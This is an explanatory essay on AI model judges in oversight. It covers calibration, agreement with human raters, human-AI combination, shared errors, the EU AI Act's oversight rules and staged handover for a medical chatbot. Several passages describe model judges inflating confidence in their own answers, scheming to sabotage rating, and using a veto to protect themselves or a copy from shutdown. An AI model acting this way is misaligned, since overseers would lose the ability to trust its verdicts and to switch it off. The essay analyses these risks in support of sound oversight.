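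Depending on how the researchers asked, the trained models were also 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. An overseer who has a model grade its own work should therefore hide whose work it is. All six models were freely downloadable and smaller than today's leading ones, so the effects may differ in size in the models that companies now use as judges.

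Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can leave the model with a similar fault. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that after such training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence hardly follows it. Reading that estimate requires access to the model's internals, which few overseers have. Without that access, they can only adjust the stated confidence using a record of the model's past accuracy, which won't help much if the stated confidence is 95% for nearly every answer.

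### Model judges against human raters

Much of the evidence on model judges measures their agreement with people. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 model judges reached the top tier, where the standard was how closely human raters agreed with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behavior, found that its model judge agreed with a human rater 86.7% of the time, compared with 88.9% for two human raters.

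Comparing a model judge's agreement with a pooled human rating to the agreement between individual raters favors the model. Suppose three raters and a model each judge 80% of answers correctly, and their errors are independent. Any two raters agree on 68% of the answers. The majority of the three is right about 90% of the time, so the model agrees with the majority on 74%. The model looks more reliable than the raters, although it is only as accurate as each of them.

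*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison fairer by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the pooled ratings of the others. It used three software tasks, such as rating how well a short message explains a change to a program. On all three, the model judges that earlier studies had found best did worse overall than the held-out humans. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

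Selecting items because human raters disagreed about them ensures that those raters agree poorly. This can make a model judge seem better than people, as sometimes happened on the most disputed items. When He and colleagues replaced the model judge with a held-out human rater on disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage.

Six raters scored 400 of the short messages from 0 to 4, and on nearly half of them the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Pooling reduces these disagreements to a single number, so a model judge whose score differs from that number may only be matching a reasonable minority of raters.

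Agreement rates also don't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters on answers to legal questions, and they agreed on 88.3%. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in only 0.9% it accepted one that people rejected. A judge this strict would suit an overseer who worries mainly about letting bad answers through, but one with the same agreement rate and the opposite bias would be dangerous.

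To show that human consensus is wrong, we need a more reliable standard to compare it with. Jain and colleagues used labels from high-quality raters, who had already marked each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. A majority vote of ordinary raters matched those labels 80.6% of the time, while a fact-checking model with a search engine matched them 87.7% of the time. An overseer who had to choose between the two should therefore have chosen the model.

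Some researchers recheck human labels that models dispute. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people judged such cases again after seeing two language models' reasons. If the people disagreed, the case went to a vote in which the models had two of the five votes. A correction in the models' favor is weak evidence under these rules, since the models argued the case and could also vote on it. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person decided every final label. On one set of questions, its judge JEV and GPT-6 disagreed in 69 cases, and the human sided with GPT-6 in 57 and with JEV in one.

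### Combining people and model judges

Jain and colleagues also combined their raters with the fact-checking model. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. If that share was above 62%, they kept the model's verdict. They sent the other 280 sentences to people, who were right about 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with the model alone to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, but the combination also beat the model alone at a range of other cut-offs.

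Accuracy rose further when raters saw the search results and quotations the model had found, without its verdict. Their majority vote was then correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had got wrong. In a later round, when raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the model's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

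Studies of a wider range of tasks have found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on scientific knowledge, facts, long documents and spotting deception. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 3,957 questions closer to real oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). In the table, "people" means the most common answer among several raters.

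| Study | People | AI alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% if people see evidence |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better side |

The gain in the middle row is about four questions out of 952, which could easily be due to chance. But in Shi and colleagues' study, people were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so an overseer who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

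It was hard to know whether to believe the model or the people. Jain and colleagues could use the model's confidence to choose between them because people did better when it was low. On the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi and colleagues improved their models' calibration by relabeling their confidence, but, as Murphy's decomposition would predict, this didn't necessarily make errors easier to identify.

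Showing people the AI's suggestions made them worse at catching its mistakes. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw its three most likely answers. Overall human accuracy hardly changed, because people did better on the questions Sonnet got right, so an overseer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the decline. People also recognised fewer of the detailed unsafe plans, 81.2% with the three suggestions compared with 89.7% without help.

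All three studies hired raters online, and a panel of experts might add more. But Shi and colleagues left out tasks that models had nearly mastered, so people may have less to add in everyday reviewing than one would expect from the 12.7% figure.

Overseers can also save human effort by asking people about only part of each case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects. A language model rated all ten, people rated only some, and a formula used both sets of ratings to predict the paper's final score. On about 3,400 conference papers, using 20% to 30% of the human ratings predicted the score about as well as using all of them. Human ratings are most useful for aspects that matter a lot to the final score and where the human rating is hard to predict from the AI's ratings. This is the redundancy condition applied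 to one aspect at a time. The final score came from human reviewers, though, so the study shows how to reproduce their judgment, including its errors, with fewer human ratings.

### Shared errors and conflicts of interest

A model judge may have a lot in common with the system it reviews. If so, its general accuracy is a poor guide to how many of that system's errors it will catch. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A judge that misses one error in ten lets five through. But a judge trained on the same data as the system may repeat many of the same falsehoods and let 30 through, even if it misses only one in ten of the errors that people make.

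Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one model judge was confident but disagreed with the label. The median verdict of three language models matched the judge's answer in 82 of them and the label in only one of the other two. An overseer who asked the three models for a second opinion would have got almost no protection. But in some cases the label may have been wrong and all the models right, and the count doesn't distinguish those cases from shared errors.

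A model judge may also have a stake in the verdict. Jain and colleagues warn that more capable systems might learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. The risk is most obvious when a model judges whether a copy of itself is safe to release. Good calibration on thousands of routine answers would provide little reassurance, because a scheming judge could be honest in every case except the one that mattered. Employees whose bonuses depend on a launch have a stake too, but Jain and colleagues point out that people have far more experience deciding when to trust each other and guarding against those who abuse that trust.

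A model judge's agreement with human raters is weaker evidence of its accuracy if it was trained on the verdicts of similar raters. Like Dawes's models of clinicians, it can be more accurate than any of the raters it was trained on and still repeat every mistake they share. If the raters all prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will also score confident answers higher, and its high agreement with the raters will look like accuracy. The overseer then has only one source of evidence, though she seems to have two, as with the copying panel.

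*EUDAIMONIA* rescored its results with two judges from other companies. Using a judge from another company removes the most direct conflict of interest but only some of the shared error. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and the human panel. People therefore made a better second opinion than another company's model, even though they were no more accurate.

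People keep this advantage only if they judge before seeing the model judge's verdict. The overseer can still show them evidence, as Jain and colleagues did, and reveal the verdict after they have recorded their own.

An overseer can also test the model and the human raters on cases with known answers. She might slip in answers that experts have confirmed are harmful, especially ones that ordinary raters have missed. If the model has inherited those raters' mistakes, it should miss the same answers. With 200 planted answers, a catch rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. However, planted answers may be easier to judge than real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

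### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, monitor them, interpret their output and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular case, and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing, migration and border control. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

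These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

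Article 14 requires that people be able to overrule a system, but not that they decide every case. It seems to allow an overseer to normally adopt a calibrated model's estimate, provided that someone has the competence and authority to depart from it. But having the power to override a model doesn't ensure that people use it well. Lange argues that his total-evidence view gives human oversight an epistemic justification as well as a moral one. That justification is weak if people see the AI's suggestions first and then repeat its errors, as many of the assisted raters did.

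### A rule for medical answers

Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot, and an overseer has to decide which of its answers to withhold. In her judgment, a miss (showing a harmful answer) is 99 times as bad as a false alarm (withholding a harmless one). If an answer has probability p of being harmful, showing it has an expected cost of 99p, and withholding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. She should withhold it if

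99p > 1 − p, which means p > 1%.

The 99 is a value judgment, which no forecasting record can supply. The probability can come from a model judge, a panel or both.

Suppose a model judge gave each of 1,000 past answers a 1% probability of being harmful, and ten turned out to be harmful. The judge looks perfectly calibrated, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so overseers can't yet tell whether such answers belong above or below the threshold. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 percentage points on either side would take about 9,500 answers.

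The overseer can compare the losses from each possible mistake. If the true rate is 0.5%, withholding 1,000 such answers causes a loss of 995 and showing them a loss of 495, so withholding increases the loss by 500. If the true rate is 1.8%, showing them causes a loss of 1,782 and withholding them a loss of 982, so showing them increases the loss by 800. If the true rate is very close to 1%, the choice makes little difference. Withholding is therefore the more cautious choice until the record is longer.

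A human panel has the same difficulty, because "three doctors thought it was safe" isn't a probability. To justify showing an answer on that basis alone, the doctors would have to be wrong less than once in 100 such cases. But a less accurate panel can still be useful. Suppose it raises an alarm over 80% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones, whatever the model judge's estimate. An alarm then multiplies the odds of harm by 8, and no alarm divides them by 4.5. If the model judge estimates a 0.5% chance of harm and the panel raises an alarm, the probability rises to 3.9%, and the overseer should withhold the answer. If the model judge estimates 2% and the panel raises no alarm, the probability falls to 0.45%, and the overseer should show it.

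### Handing over in stages

The company has no joint record when it starts. It can collect one by handing over decisions in stages.

| Stage | Who decides | When to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The panel, without seeing the model judge's probabilities | To stage 2, when the joint record shows that the model judge adds information |
| 2 | A formula that combines both | To stage 3, when dropping the panel's estimates would make too little difference to matter |
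| 3 | The model judge, with random human checks | Back to stage 2, when the checks find too much harm |

Stage 1 may last a long time because harm is rare. If ten answers in 1,000 are harmful and the model judge catches eight while the panel catches seven, the overseer learns almost nothing about which is better. Planted cases whose correct verdicts are known can speed up the comparison, but they can't show how often real answers are harmful.

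The overseer should write down in advance how many harmful answers in a month's checks will trigger reverting. Suppose that at stage 3 the model judge gives the answers it lets through an average 0.2% probability of being harmful, and people check 1,000 of those answers each month. About two should be harmful, and the overseer could set the trigger at six. If the true rate is 0.2%, six or more will turn up by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 1%, a month's checks will set off the trigger about 93% of the time, or 81% if the checkers miss one harmful answer in five. Experts have to confirm each alarm before it counts, because a panel that wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers would otherwise set off the trigger every month.

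The checks have to be random, because people who see only the answers the model judge is unsure about will never find its confident mistakes. They should also include some withheld answers, to show how many patients are going without harmless advice. The checkers should give their own estimates blind, to keep the joint record going. Decisions should go back to stage 2 whenever there is a new version of the chatbot or the judge, or a new group of patients, even if no one has been harmed.

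### Letting either side stop an action

A simpler arrangement gives the model judge and the panel each a veto over any answer. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Each side alone would stop 80 of the harmful answers and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, and their errors are independent within each group. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 99.

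| Rule | Harmful answers shown | Harmless answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side decides alone | 20 | 990 | 2,970 |
| Either side can stop an answer | 4 | 1,881 | 2,277 |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36 | 99 | 3,663 |

The second veto nearly doubles the number of harmless answers withheld, adding 891 false alarms. Given how the two kinds of error are weighted here, it is worth having if it stops more than nine of the 20 harmful answers that the first judge misses. It stops 16 if the judges' errors are independent. But a second judge that tends to miss the same answers might stop only five, and the overseer would then do better without it.

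A veto is also cruder than combining the two estimates. If the model judge gives a 0.01% chance of harm and the panel raises an alarm, the combined probability is about 0.08%, far below the threshold, but a veto would still withhold the answer. The overseer might accept losing such answers while she has no record of the model's and the panel's judgments on the same cases, which she would need to estimate a formula for combining them.

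Vetoes make the most sense when stopping does little harm and going ahead is hard to undo. Delaying a release by a month costs money and keeps a useful system from its users, but a company that has published a model's files can't retrieve them. An objection from either the model judge or the human reviewers could therefore be enough to delay a release until someone has investigated. The model judge should have no veto when people want to switch a system off, since a judge with a stake in the outcome could use it to protect itself or a copy. Stopping can also be dangerous. Article 14 requires that a high-risk system be able to halt "in a safe state", and for a system that controls a patient's ventilator, someone has to work out beforehand what that state is.
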